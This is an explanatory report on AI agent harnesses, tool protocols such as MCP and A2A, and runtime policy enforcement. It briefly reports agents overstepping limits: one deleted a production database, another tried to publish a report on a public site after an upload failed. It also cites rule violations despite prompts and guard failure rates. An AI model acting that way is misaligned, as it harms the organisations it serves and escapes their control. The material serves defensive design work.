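# Will AI agents come to share a standard autonomy layer? Prospects, safety and competition

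## The software between an AI model and its actions

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, connected to software that lets it take actions such as sending messages, editing files, running programs and placing orders. A language model produces only text. The software turns some of that text into actions and can refuse to carry out others. The autonomy layer is the part of this software, together with its rules, that determines which tools an agent can use, what it may do on its own and what is recorded. Most companies that sell agents build this layer in their own way. A few parts of it, especially the connection between agents and tools, now follow shared protocols, which are agreed formats that let separately built programs work together. Whether the other parts will also adopt shared protocols is an open question, and the answer matters for the safety of agents and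 for competition among the companies that sell them.

### One email, step by step

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to email the quarterly sales report to Dana in finance. The assistant has three tools, one for searching the company's files, one for looking up addresses and one for sending mail.

The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, starts by assembling a prompt from standing instructions, the worker's request and a description of each tool, with its name and the arguments it takes. The model's first output is a short structured request, known as a tool call, to search the files for the report. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model's next output is a call to the address tool, which the harness handles in the same way.

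*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows the messages exchanged in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each tool call is a small record with the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. The result comes back as a second record with the same identifier, so the model's next input pairs each call with its result. Codex resends the full conversation with each request because its designers chose not to rely on OpenAI's servers to store it between requests.

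On the third pass, the model outputs a call to the mail tool, with Dana's address and the report attached. No email has gone out yet. The harness checks the call against its rules and can run it, hold it until the worker approves, or refuse it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rejection message replaces the tool's result if the call is refused. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model then typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed. If the email goes out, the harness returns the confirmation, and the model writes a message telling the worker that it was sent. The loop ends because that message contains no tool call.

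Competing vendors describe this loop in much the same way. In OpenAI's developer guide, the application executes tool calls outside the model. In GitHub's documentation for its Copilot agent, the model determines whether the loop continues, and the surrounding program runs the tools. Some tools are exceptions. The model provider's own service supplies web search in Codex, for instance, so the customer's harness does not execute those calls. For all other calls, including the email, every effect on the world passes through ordinary code that people wrote and can change.

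### Model, harness, environment and platform

The vocabulary is still loose. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 report from the United Nations University Institute in Macau, probably draws the most useful boundaries, because it separates the harness from the environment and the platform, which people often confuse with it. The environment is the setting in which the agent does its task, which for the email assistant means the company's files, address book and mail server. The platform is the commercial or institutional channel through which a customer gets the agent, such as an app marketplace or a paid connection to a model. The harness sits between the two, where it controls the path from the model's output to any outside action, keeps state from one model call to the next, limits which actions can happen, and holds memory and recovery outside the model. An agent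 is then a model running inside a harness, so the same model in two different harnesses counts as two agents.

Other writers divide the software differently. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, but its "harness" covers only the instructions and guardrails, and its "environment" includes the product where the agent runs, part of which Liu would count as platform. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four necessary conditions: a loop, a tool interface, management of what enters the model's context, and control mechanisms. The disagreement matters in practice because, as Gertler, Novelli and Floridi point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), two products can both claim a "control layer" and still grant their agents very different authority.

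The autonomy layer overlaps only partly with the harness. A harness also does work that has little to do with authority, such as summarising a long conversation to fit the model's input limit. Some controls sit outside the harness, for example in a gateway, a server through which an organisation routes its agents' traffic to check and log it. *The Agent Access Model*, from Cloudflare, which sells network services, has the harness enforce rules on tool calls and the network enforce rules on the data that agents send and receive.

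### What an agent may do alone

An agent's autonomy is what it may do without a person's approval, which is separate from its capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision, since a developer can choose how involved the user has to be without changing the model or its tools. They name five levels after the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. If the office worker is an operator, the email assistant suggests wording on request and sends nothing. If the worker is an approver, the assistant finds the report, writes the message and stops before sending. If the worker is an observer, the assistant sends the message and the worker can read about it afterwards. The assistant has the same model and three tools in each case. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations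 of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent. An assistant that gets approval for every step from a supervising program therefore has low autonomy by their definition, but it would have high autonomy under a definition that counted only a person's approval.

That difference had a practical effect in August 2026, when Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A classifier (a separate automated check) now allows or blocks actions that the harness used to ask the user about. The harness goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The change gave agents on those plans more autonomy through a harness setting, without the need to retrain the model.

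Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with evidence that human approval had become a weak safeguard. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also worked in a mock project where mistakes had no consequences for them, so the 13.6% may understate the care people take with their own files. The 97% comes from real use, but most of those prompts were probably harmless. Even so, these figures make it hard to treat a click on "approve" as proof that someone checked the action.

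### The working parts

Tool access determines what the assistant can reach. Without a mail tool it cannot send the report, however free it is otherwise. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent with only a calculator, which can run unsupervised in the background and so have high autonomy but very little reach. Many products now connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared protocol for accessing tools and data.

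The assistant might also ask a separate document agent to turn the sales figures into a PDF. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a shared protocol for handing over tasks like this. Liu warns that a helper agent can end up with wider permissions than the agent that called it if nobody specifies which ones it inherits.

Run-time limits apply while the agent works. Some cover the whole run. For example, Anthropic's development kit lets a developer cap the number of passes through the loop or the money spent. Without a cap, the loop runs until the model finishes. Other limits govern particular actions, and Gertler and colleagues insist on distinguishing sandboxes from permission rules. A sandbox is a technical boundary around the files, networks and programs that the agent can touch. A permission rule determines which actions inside that boundary need approval. Either can fail while the other works. An assistant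 confined to the company's mail system can still send the report to the wrong colleague, and no approval rule will contain a program that has already broken out of its sandbox. If a supplier advertises a single "security layer", the buyer cannot tell which of these failures to worry about.

Identity concerns whose name the email is sent in and the permission behind it. This gets complicated when an agent calls a tool that calls another agent, which then acts for the original worker. Records cover which calls ran, who approved them and which rules were in force at the time. Recording the rules is harder than it sounds because a harness's settings can change during a run. Gertler and colleagues propose that a harness should record its configuration at the start, every material change, and its state at the end. They conclude from Claude Code's public documentation that it does not produce these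 as dedicated records, although its logs allow a partial reconstruction.

### Three degrees of "common"

A common layer can mean a shared specification, a shared implementation or a shared operator, and email has an example of each. Gmail and Outlook share a specification. They can exchange messages because both follow the same published rules for mail, although Google and Microsoft wrote their programs separately. Two firms that install and run the same mail-server program on their own machines share an implementation. Two firms that rent their mailboxes from Google share an operator.

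The arguments about safety and market power depend on whether agents share a specification, code or an operator. Under a shared specification, rivals can each write their own product, so a programming mistake in one doesn't spread to the others, but a mistake in the specification affects everyone who follows it. A mistake in shared code reaches every product that includes it. Liu gives the example of axios, a free package that programs use to make web requests, with about 100 million downloads a week. In March 2026 an attacker took over a maintainer's account and published versions that installed malicious software. The security firm Wiz reported the package in roughly 80% of cloud and code environments, and the malicious code running in around 3% of those affected. Shared code can create this risk even when no company dominates a market. A shared operator adds further exposure because its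 outages stop all its customers at once and it also sets their prices and terms.

Proposals for agents tend to bundle a specification with an implementation. Microsoft describes its Agent Control Specification, a format for writing limits on agents, as both a specification and a reference implementation. Its demonstration applies one rule, that an email agent must not write to outsiders, to a program in Python and another in Node, a system for running JavaScript. Both programs block the message, but both load the same core Microsoft code. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that a shared implementation gives consistent results, but weaker evidence that two independent teams working only from the written specification would get the same verdict.

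### When a standard layer will have emerged

A reasonable test of whether AI agents share a standard autonomy layer is whether new deployments normally let an organisation write a limit once and have software enforce it unchanged on agents from several competing vendors.

Suppose a company sets the limit "no sales report leaves the company by email". Writing it into each agent's prompt would not satisfy the test, because a prompt cannot enforce a limit. Cloudflare notes that text hidden in the data a model reads can manipulate the model into unsafe actions. Swapping models inside one harness would not be enough either. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* observes that some harnesses accept any model, while Claude Code and Codex are tightly coupled to their makers' models. The case to look for is therefore a rule that binds both Claude Code and Codex.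 The second condition rules out pilots and demonstrations.

When Microsoft announced its specification, it said that a company using several agent frameworks had to rewrite the same policy for each one, and that its security team had no single place to write or audit the rules. Microsoft has a remedy to promote, but Liu's comparison of more than a dozen agent systems also points to this problem. The harnesses are similar in many respects, such as capping the number of loop passes, running only read-only tools in parallel and storing oversized results on disk. They differ in how many permission checks they apply to a tool call and how strictly they isolate helper agents. The similarities save engineers some thinking, but the company still has to write its email rule twice.

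A shared tool connector does not meet the test either. Suppose Claude Code and Codex both reach the company's mail through the same MCP connector. Both can send the report, but each one's harness settings determine whether it asks first. Bolin states that Codex's sandbox covers only the command-line tool Codex supplies, and that tools provided through MCP must enforce their own guardrails.

A limit built into a connector applies to every agent that uses it. If a company's mail tool rejects outside addresses, the company has to write that rule only once for that tool. But a connector often has too little information to apply the right limit. In Microsoft's example, permission to post in the chat service Slack is harmless when an agent shares a meeting summary and dangerous once the same agent has read a confidential document. A connector that receives only the outgoing message cannot distinguish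 the two cases. An agent that fails by one route may also try another. Anthropic reports an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A rule in the drive's connector would not have covered the second attempt, but Claude Code's classifier stopped it because the harness routes tool calls of every kind through that check.

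## How shared protocols connect agents to tools and to each other

The autonomy layer has converged furthest in how agents connect to tools. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted it since December 2025. Competing products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Cursor all support MCP. Other shared formats cover how agents hand work to each other, the written instructions they read, and the calls a harness makes to a model.

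### The email request over MCP

An MCP connection links a client, which is part of the harness, to a server. The server is a program that gives the client access to a tool or data source, such as the company's mail system. It can run on the worker's own computer or be reached over the internet. The client and server exchange short messages in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data.

The client first sends the mail server a `tools/list` request to discover which tools it offers, and the server replies with a list. Under the current specification, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema listing the arguments the tool accepts and their types. The mail server's entry might be named `send_email`, with the description "Send an email from the user's account" and a schema that requires a recipient and a subject. The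 harness copies this entry into the prompt, where it is usually the only information the model has about the tool. The list can vary with the credentials attached to the request, so the server can leave out `send_email` for a worker who may only read mail.

When the model outputs a call to the mail tool, the harness turns it into an MCP message. Without the version and capability data that accompany every request, the message looks like this:

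```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "dana@example.com",
      "subject": "Quarterly sales report",
      "attachment": "file_381"
    }
  }
}
```

The attachment is an identifier that the earlier file search returned. The mail server checks the arguments and sends the email. It then returns a result with the same `id`, a line of text such as "Message sent", and a flag showing that no error occurred. The harness adds the text to the conversation.

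If a call fails, the form of the reply depends on whether the model can probably fix the problem. A call to a tool that doesn't exist produces a protocol error, which models seldom recover from. An invalid address produces an ordinary result with the error flag set and an explanation, so the model can correct the address and try again. The server can also reply that it needs more input, such as the worker's confirmation. The client then collects that input and repeats the call with it attached.

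### What MCP leaves to the harness

This exchange does not establish whether the assistant was right to send the email. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a person "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a tool call. In technical standards that word marks a recommendation, so a client that never asks anyone still complies. Most of the firm requirements apply to servers, which must validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls.

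The harness therefore selects which tools the model sees and which calls need approval. It also has to resolve name clashes. MCP tool names are expected to be unique only within one server, so the file server and the address server may both offer a tool named `search`. Servers can attach notes about a tool's behaviour, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server. A harness would break this rule if it skipped approval because an unknown mail server described its tool as harmless.

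Approving a server once may not be enough either. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) found that 51.1% of the servers with more than one version in the public MCP registry, a directory of servers, had changed what they advertised between versions. Some of these changes are surely ordinary product updates. But 4.2% had redirected their address to a different host while keeping the same registry identity, and the protocol does not notify installed clients when this happens.

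Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of MCP's limits in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*. They argue that a tool description can specify how an agent should make a call without establishing that the call is authorised or safe in context. They recommend pairing MCP with explicit controls in the harness.

### The integration arithmetic

Without a shared protocol, every pairing of an agent product with a tool needs its own connector. Ten agent products and 1,000 tools need 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each agent product implements the client side once and each tool implements the server side once, which makes 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 implementations. The saving depends on having many agent products and many tools. With a single agent product, 1,000 tools need 1,000 connectors without the protocol and 1,001 implementations with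 it.

The 10,000 is an upper limit, since nobody wants every pairing. The 1,010 is optimistic, because it assumes each implementation is complete. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) cites an analysis of 116 official MCP servers in which most tools were thin wrappers around an existing programming interface and exposed a median of only 19% of its operations. An assistant might reach the company's mail through MCP but be unable to recall a message.

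More importantly for a standard autonomy layer, a shared protocol doesn't similarly reduce the work of setting limits on what agents can do, because each harness has its own permission settings. A company with ten agent products and 1,000 tools could need only 1,010 connectors but still have up to 10,000 combinations of product and tool to write rules for. Building rules into the tools' own servers can avoid only some of that work.

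### What changed in July 2026

The specification of 28 July 2026 is the largest revision since MCP's launch. Under earlier versions, the client and server began a connection with a handshake, agreeing on a protocol version and declaring their features. The server could also issue a session identifier for later requests. This worked well for a server on one computer. But a busy mail service runs many copies of its server and spreads requests among them, so the copy that received a client's second request might have no record of the first. Operators had to send each client back to the same copy or give all the copies shared storage.

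The final version removes the handshake and the session. Each request carries its protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. This was one of the most frequent requests from developers who wanted better reliability and scale, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's release announcement. To keep data between calls, a server now returns a label, such as a draft's identifier, and the model passes it back as an argument. The maintainers found that this works better than hidden session data because the model can read the label and use it with other tools.

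Requests sent over the web must also carry the tool's name in a header, outside the message body. A gateway can use the header to block every `send_email` call without opening the message. To block only emails to outsiders, it usually has to read the body, which contains the recipient's address. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) includes an option to copy chosen arguments into headers, but the specification advises against using it for personal data, which would normally include an email address.

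Authorisation, where implementers had reported spending most of their integration time, now has stricter rules. If a login service names itself in its response, the client must check that name against the service it expected. The client also must not reuse credentials from one login service with another. These rules make an assistant less likely to hand its credentials to the wrong service, but they do not settle whose authority it has when it sends the email.

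The revision also brought a deprecation policy. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) policy document, large companies at a maintainers' meeting in March 2026 had described indefinite support for past versions as "corrosive tech debt". A feature now stays in the specification for at least twelve months after the maintainers mark it for removal. For active security risks, the minimum is 90 days, according to Real Python (2026), a site for programmers. One of the first features marked for removal is MCP's logging, and the maintainers point developers to OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software, as a replacement.

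That policy covers individual features but sets no date for retiring old versions of the whole protocol, which remain common. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sent an old-style and a new-style opening request to 1,000 remote servers chosen at random from the official registry, in October and again in November. Among servers whose version was visible, 80% responded only to the old-style request in October and 73% in November. After accounting for companies that run many of the sampled servers, the researchers found a plausible range of 59% to 82% for November. Another 275 servers required credentials in November, so the researchers couldn't see their versions, and these servers may be more up to date than the rest.

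Of the 422 servers that responded only to the old handshake in October and whose version was visible both times, 27 had added the new version by November and none had dropped the old one. Sixteen of those 27 belonged to one domain.

Adoption also started slowly among clients, the products that connect to these servers. Zuplo, which sells gateways, found in its *MCP compatibility matrix* (2026) that two of 22 clients, both developer tools, used the new version at the end of July. That was three days after the release, when Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support as still being rolled out, so the December figure is probably higher. For now, "supports MCP" can mean either of two ways of starting communication between client and server. Software that handles both hides the difference from users, and Wang and colleagues recommend that clients keep the old handshake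 as a fallback.

### Whether optional extensions could split the standard

The July version also gave official status to extensions, which are optional additions to the core protocol. One of them, MCP Apps, lets a server display an interactive window inside the conversation. Another, Tasks, handles long-running work and used to be an experimental part of the core. The maintainers wanted a small, stable core, with new features developed separately.

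Arcade, which sells an MCP gateway, argues that this will fragment the protocol. In its example, a developer builds a tool that drafts an email and uses MCP Apps to show the user a preview with a send button. The preview works in Claude, but users whose client lacks the extension never see it, and the developer can't fix that. Arcade also expects rival vendors to publish competing extensions for the same feature, such as memory, so tool makers would have to support both.

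Arcade sells a product as the remedy, and part of its case is out of date. It objected that an approved extension could change incompatibly at any time. Under rules the maintainers adopted in autumn 2026, described in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, an extension passes through experimental and beta stages before it becomes stable. To become stable, it needs an independently built client and server that work together. After that, it can change only when a new version of the core is released, which the project plans to do twice a year from March 2027.

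The rest of the objection still holds. Extensions are off by default, and development kits don't have to support any of them. *Extensions* (Alexander, 2025), the proposal that founded the framework, explicitly allows developers to build competing extensions.

The core protocol limits the damage when only one side supports an extension. The supporting side must fall back to ordinary MCP or, if the extension is mandatory, refuse the request. Falling back is harmless when the missing feature is a map or a chart, but riskier when it is a control. In Arcade's example, the preview gives the user a chance to notice a wrong recipient, and a server that falls back to plain text may send the email without showing the preview. A developer who relies on an extension for safety would have to make it mandatory and accept losing some clients.

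Early support was strongest for display features. Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix* listed eleven clients around the time of the July release, and all of them supported MCP Apps, the extension for display features. Only one supported the extension that lets an organisation's own login system manage access to MCP servers, and none supported the extension that lets software sign in without a person present. Volunteers maintain the list, so a blank may mean that nobody reported support. The organisation-login extension has become stable since then, according to Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the project's announcements.

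A split into incompatible protocols looks unlikely as long as clients and servers share the core. More plausibly, tool calls will work almost everywhere, while support for controls will vary from product to product. That would be enough for most tool makers, but a company trying to apply one rule to all its agents would gain much less.

Even the sales report's attachment is only partly covered by the standard. MCP has no common method for moving large files, so developers invent their own. In November 2026, a working group published a draft extension that has the harness get the user's approval before sending a file. If no user is present, "agent policy", which the company has to supply, determines whether the file can be sent.

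### Handing a task to another agent

Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025. It covers requests between agents, such as asking the document agent, which may come from another vendor, to turn a spreadsheet of sales figures into a PDF with charts.

The email assistant first reads the document agent's card, a short published file that gives the agent's name, its web address, the kinds of work it accepts and how callers must sign in. The card serves a similar purpose to MCP's tool list, but it describes general skills such as "produce a formatted report", while a tool description specifies exact arguments.

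The assistant then sends a message with the spreadsheet and the instructions. The document agent can open a task with its own identifier and a state both sides can follow. The task begins as submitted and moves to working. If the document agent needs to know which quarter to chart, the state changes to input-required, and the assistant replies under the same task identifier. A similar state covers missing credentials. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If it completes, the document agent returns the PDF as an artifact, A2A's term for a finished output, and the assistant can attach it to the email.

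Task states are useful because the work may take minutes or hours, and the assistant can check on it or receive updates while doing something else. MCP's Tasks extension now offers something similar for slow tools, and a developer can also present a whole agent as a single MCP tool. The boundary between the two protocols is therefore partly a matter of convention.

A2A's main design choice is to let the document agent keep its plans, tools and prompts private, so companies can cooperate without exposing how their agents work. Xiong and colleagues point out that this makes failures harder to diagnose and responsibility harder to assign. They expect production systems to need more detailed records than the protocol guarantees. They also see no settled method for validating agent cards at scale, so the assistant may have little basis for trusting the information in a card.

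A2A creates a second way to break the rule that no sales report leaves the company by email. The assistant's harness can block its own mail tool, but the document agent may also have one, under rules that the assistant cannot see. A completed task shows that the PDF exists, but not where else the spreadsheet went.

### Shared instructions and a shared way to call models

AGENTS.md is a text file that developers keep with a project's code. It has no required fields. A typical file explains how to run the tests, which conventions to follow and which folders to leave alone. A harness that supports the format adds the file's text to the model's prompt, so a team can write its guidance once for coding agents from several vendors.

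Agent Skills, a format that Anthropic created, packages instructions for a particular kind of job. A skill is a folder with a file named `SKILL.md`, which begins with a name and a short description. The folder can also include scripts and reference documents. To save space in the prompt, the harness first shows the model only the name and description, and the full instructions load when the job needs them. A skill for quarterly reports might contain the house style and a script that checks the totals. An MCP extension for distributing skills reached beta in 2026, so a mail server could supply a guide to writing good emails along with its tools.

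If the company adds "never email sales reports to outsiders" to AGENTS.md, it writes the rule once and every agent that reads the file receives it. But the rule is only part of the prompt, and no software enforces it. The same is true of a skill, unless the harness separately restricts the tools the model can use while following it. Xiong and colleagues therefore seem too generous when they describe AGENTS.md as a "lightweight governance overlay" that constrains what an agent may do.

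Open Responses defines how a harness sends the conversation and tool descriptions to a model, and how the model's text and tool calls come back. OpenAI published it in January 2026 with support from other companies, including Hugging Face, and based it on its existing interface for its own models. A developer whose harness uses the format can send the same kind of request to any provider that supports it, with less translation code. Models can still differ in how well they choose when to call the mail tool, and the harness usually controls whether that call runs.

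### What the adoption figures count

The available figures are mostly about MCP, and they measure quite different things.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 500 million a month | July 2026 | Downloads of the main MCP development kits (Model Context Protocol) |
| More than 5 billion | November 2026 | All downloads of the kits since launch (Releasebot) |
| 49,562 | October 2026 | Records in the official registry (Wang and colleagues) |
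| 33,319 | June 2026 | MCP-related GitHub repositories that passed an activity filter (Chidambaram and colleagues) |
| More than 950 | July 2026 | Servers in Claude's own directory (Anthropic) |

Downloads are the least reliable measure of the number of users. Automated systems often download a kit again each time they rebuild a program, so one busy team can account for thousands of downloads. The trend is more informative than the total. Over 4.5 billion of the 5 billion downloads came in the most recent year.

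Registry listings overstate the number of working servers. Of the 1,000 servers in Wang and colleagues' sample, 40 were unreachable in October and 119 in November. Kraishan counted 21,643 servers in the same registry in August, which suggests rapid growth, although the two studies may have counted entries differently.

The GitHub count excludes many abandoned experiments. Chidambaram and colleagues started with 148,919 distinct repositories and kept those with recent activity, some code, and at least three stars, three contributors or 50 saved changes. Of the remaining repositories, 93.7% used MCP as a means to some other end, such as email access or trading, as one would expect if people find the protocol useful. The number of new repositories peaked in March 2026. These figures don't measure how often people run the software.

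There is less evidence of actual use. Anthropic reports that millions of people use the servers in its directory every day. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, said in the July release announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of its customers' interactive queries each month. It attributed this to MCP, but it is only one company, and its customers are mostly engineers.

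For the other formats, the public figures mainly measure declared support. Google launched A2A with more than 50 partner companies, but being a listed partner does not mean that a company's agents exchange tasks with those of other companies. The Linux Foundation reported in December 2025 that more than 60,000 open-source projects had an AGENTS.md file, a count that includes projects whether or not an agent ever reads the file.

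## How limits on an agent are enforced while it runs

A rule in AGENTS.md reaches the model only as text in its prompt. Enforcing the rule requires software outside the model that can inspect each proposed action and stop it. Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and other coding agents offer hooks where such software can be attached, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. At a hook, the harness runs a customer's own code before it carries out an action. Hooks differ between products, so a company has to connect its rules to each product separately.

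Three projects from the first half of 2026 try to reduce that work: Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, the Agent Control Standard, and Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM). The first two are separate projects, although both use the initials ACS.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a limit

The model receives the rules in its prompt in the same stream of text as the worker's request, the retrieved files and the tool results. Microsoft notes that an attacker may have written some of that text. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls these rules "Pretty Please" policies. They can guide the model towards a sensible plan, but the paper advises against relying on them where software can enforce the same limits.

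An agent can also break a rule it can state. Resilient Cyber describes the PocketOS incident, in which a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a production database in nine seconds and could still list the safety rules it had violated.

Prompts reduce violations, though by very different amounts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested five models on 60 risky cases each. The models broke the organisation's rules in 286 of 300 runs (95.3%) when given no policy, and in 122 (40.7%) when the prompt included general rules. Some of the remaining violations probably occurred because the prompt left out facts about the specific entities involved, which the agents needed to apply the rules.

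The same text can push two models in opposite directions. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested assistants for security teams on 200 incidents, with and without a written policy. The policy slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 and greatly increased them for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test covered only rules about which actions need approval, but it suggests that one prompt may not work across vendors.

Results for a newer model are better. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent without the policy made a forbidden call in over 98% of the episodes designed to provoke one. Claude Sonnet 5, with the policy in its prompt, did so in 14.8% of episodes in familiar domains and 13.2% in unfamiliar ones. That is a large improvement, but few companies would accept a mail filter with such a high failure rate.

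### What a check outside the model adds

A check that runs outside the model can stop an action even when the model has misread or ignored its instructions. For example, if a mail tool may send only to company addresses, a few lines of code can compare the recipient with a list and give the same answer every time. In the *SOCpilot* test, a fixed check that removed unapproved actions reduced risk without reducing how much of the task the assistants covered.

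Other rules require judgement. A travel company might require its agent to offer insurance and record the customer's reply before booking a flight. *PolicyGuard* (2026) puts a second model between the agent and its tools to catch such omissions. The second model reads the whole conversation and, if a step is missing, returns an explanation of what the agent still has to do. This suits cases where the customer and the agent are both honest and the agent has skipped a step.

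Moving a check outside the agent does not make it reliable if the check is itself a model. The trained guard in *AgentPolicyForge* let through 8.2% of violations in familiar domains and 7.9% in unfamiliar ones. It also wrongly rejected 7.5% of harmless requests in familiar domains and 5.9% in unfamiliar ones. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly rejected more when it policed itself, but the set-ups differed because Sonnet could revise its plan, while the guard only judged fixed proposals.

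Some fixed rules depend on where information came from. A chronological log can show that an assistant opened a sales report before it wrote an email, but not whether the email used anything from the report. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a system called PCAS that records these dependencies as a graph. Before an action runs, PCAS checks written rules against the graph, so enforcing the rules doesn't depend on whether the model follows them. A rule could block an email whose content depends on the sales report while allowing an unrelated email later in the same session.

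### One email through Microsoft's specification

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, announced in June 2026, separates deciding from enforcing. The host (the harness or the program around it) collects information about the agent's next step and sends it to a policy engine. The engine returns a verdict, and the host must then act on it.

A company writes a file called a manifest that assigns policies to particular moments in the agent's run. The policies can be written in Rego or Cedar, two existing languages for access rules. Engines for those languages can already decide whether a user may open a file, but they have no built-in representation of an agent's loop. Microsoft's specification adds rules for when to consult the engine, what information to send it, and how to interpret its reply.

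There are eight such moments, or interception points. For the email assistant, they could work like this:

| Interception point | What a rule could inspect |
|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | The assistant's configuration, before the session begins |
| `input` | The worker's request |
| `pre_model_call` | The full prompt, including the tool descriptions |
| `post_model_call` | The model's response, before the harness acts on it |
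| `pre_tool_call` | The recipient and attachment, before the mail tool runs |
| `post_tool_call` | The file search's result, before the model reads it |
| `output` | The final message to the worker |
| `agent_shutdown` | The session's summary, for logging and audit |

Suppose the assistant is about to send the report to a customer. The input to the policy engine might be:

```json
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
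  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "path": "$.tool_call.args",
    "value": {
      "to": "buyer@customer.example",
      "attachment": "file_381"
    }
  },
  "snapshot": {
    "ifc": { "source_labels": ["confidential"] }
  },
  "annotations": {},
  "tool": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "clearance": ["internal"]
  }
}
```

The `policy_target` is the item being judged, here the arguments of the tool call. The `snapshot` holds any wider context the host supplies, such as the user's role, earlier tool calls and the sensitivity of the data. The `annotations` field can hold evidence from classifiers or other models, and `tool` holds the company's description of the mail tool.

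In Microsoft's demonstration with Python and Node, one Rego rule at `pre_tool_call` returns `deny` if the recipient's address is outside the company. The developer writes a few lines in each language to load the manifest and call the engine but does not rewrite the rule. Microsoft's automated tests compare its .NET and Rust versions in the same way, and those versions also share its core code.

That rule blocks every email to an outsider, which is stricter than the company's ban on sending out sales reports. A narrower rule would use the `confidential` label in the snapshot. The engine stores nothing between checks, so the host must record that the assistant has opened a confidential file and pass on the label at each later check.

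The engine can return four main verdicts: `allow` lets the email through, `warn` lets it through but records or displays a warning, `deny` blocks it, and `escalate` sends it to an approver. Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, which documents the version inside Microsoft's wider toolkit, adds `transform`. Under `transform`, the host replaces the proposed content, for example by removing a customer's phone number. The original specification handles such changes as effects attached to a verdict, so the two versions already differ slightly.

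If the engine hits an error, it returns `deny`. If a rule calls for escalation and no approver is available, the host must block the action. Engineers call this failing closed. The guarantee covers failures in the engine, but not a host that never calls the engine or ignores its answer. The engine is deterministic in that it gives the same verdict for the same evidence, but a model that supplies some of that evidence may produce different assessments of the same email.

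Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes the software as a public preview whose details may change. The partners that endorse it include IBM, KPMG and CrewAI, which makes an agent framework, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Geordie, a security company, can import and export policies in the specification's format, and Aviatrix, which sells network security, turns a policy file into firewall rules. A firewall can stop an agent from reaching a forbidden tool even if the agent's harness never checks the policy, but it is less precise for enforcing a rule about one recipient or attachment.

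### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard launched on 27 May 2026. It originated at Zenity, an AI security start-up, according to Futurum Group's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), an open community that publishes security guidance, announced that it had received the standard as a donation.

Its basic mechanism resembles Microsoft's. Before an action, the agent's host calls a hook, which sends the details to a "guardian agent" that returns a verdict. Despite the name, the guardian can be an ordinary program that applies fixed rules. Agent Control Standard's launch announcement lists hooks for receiving input, calling a tool, moving from planning to execution, storing a memory, running code and starting a sub-agent. Microsoft's specification has eight steps, none specifically for memory or sub-agents,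 so its rules can cover those only where the host presents them as one of the eight, such as a tool call.

The announcement lists three verdicts: allow, deny and modify. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) describes two more in version 0.1.0, which let the guardian ask about an action or defer it. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, helped found the project. Fogel also says that a simple product can implement a small mandatory core and ignore the optional profiles. Buyers will therefore need to know which profiles a product supports, much as they need to check which MCP extensions a client has.

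The standard also covers tracing and inventory, which are outside the core of Microsoft's specification. For tracing, it extends OpenTelemetry and OCSF, a common format for security events, so that an agent's decisions appear in the monitoring tools a company already uses. For inventory, it defines a live list of the models, tools, MCP servers and memory stores that make up an agent. A list compiled at installation could soon be wrong, because many MCP servers change what they advertise between versions.

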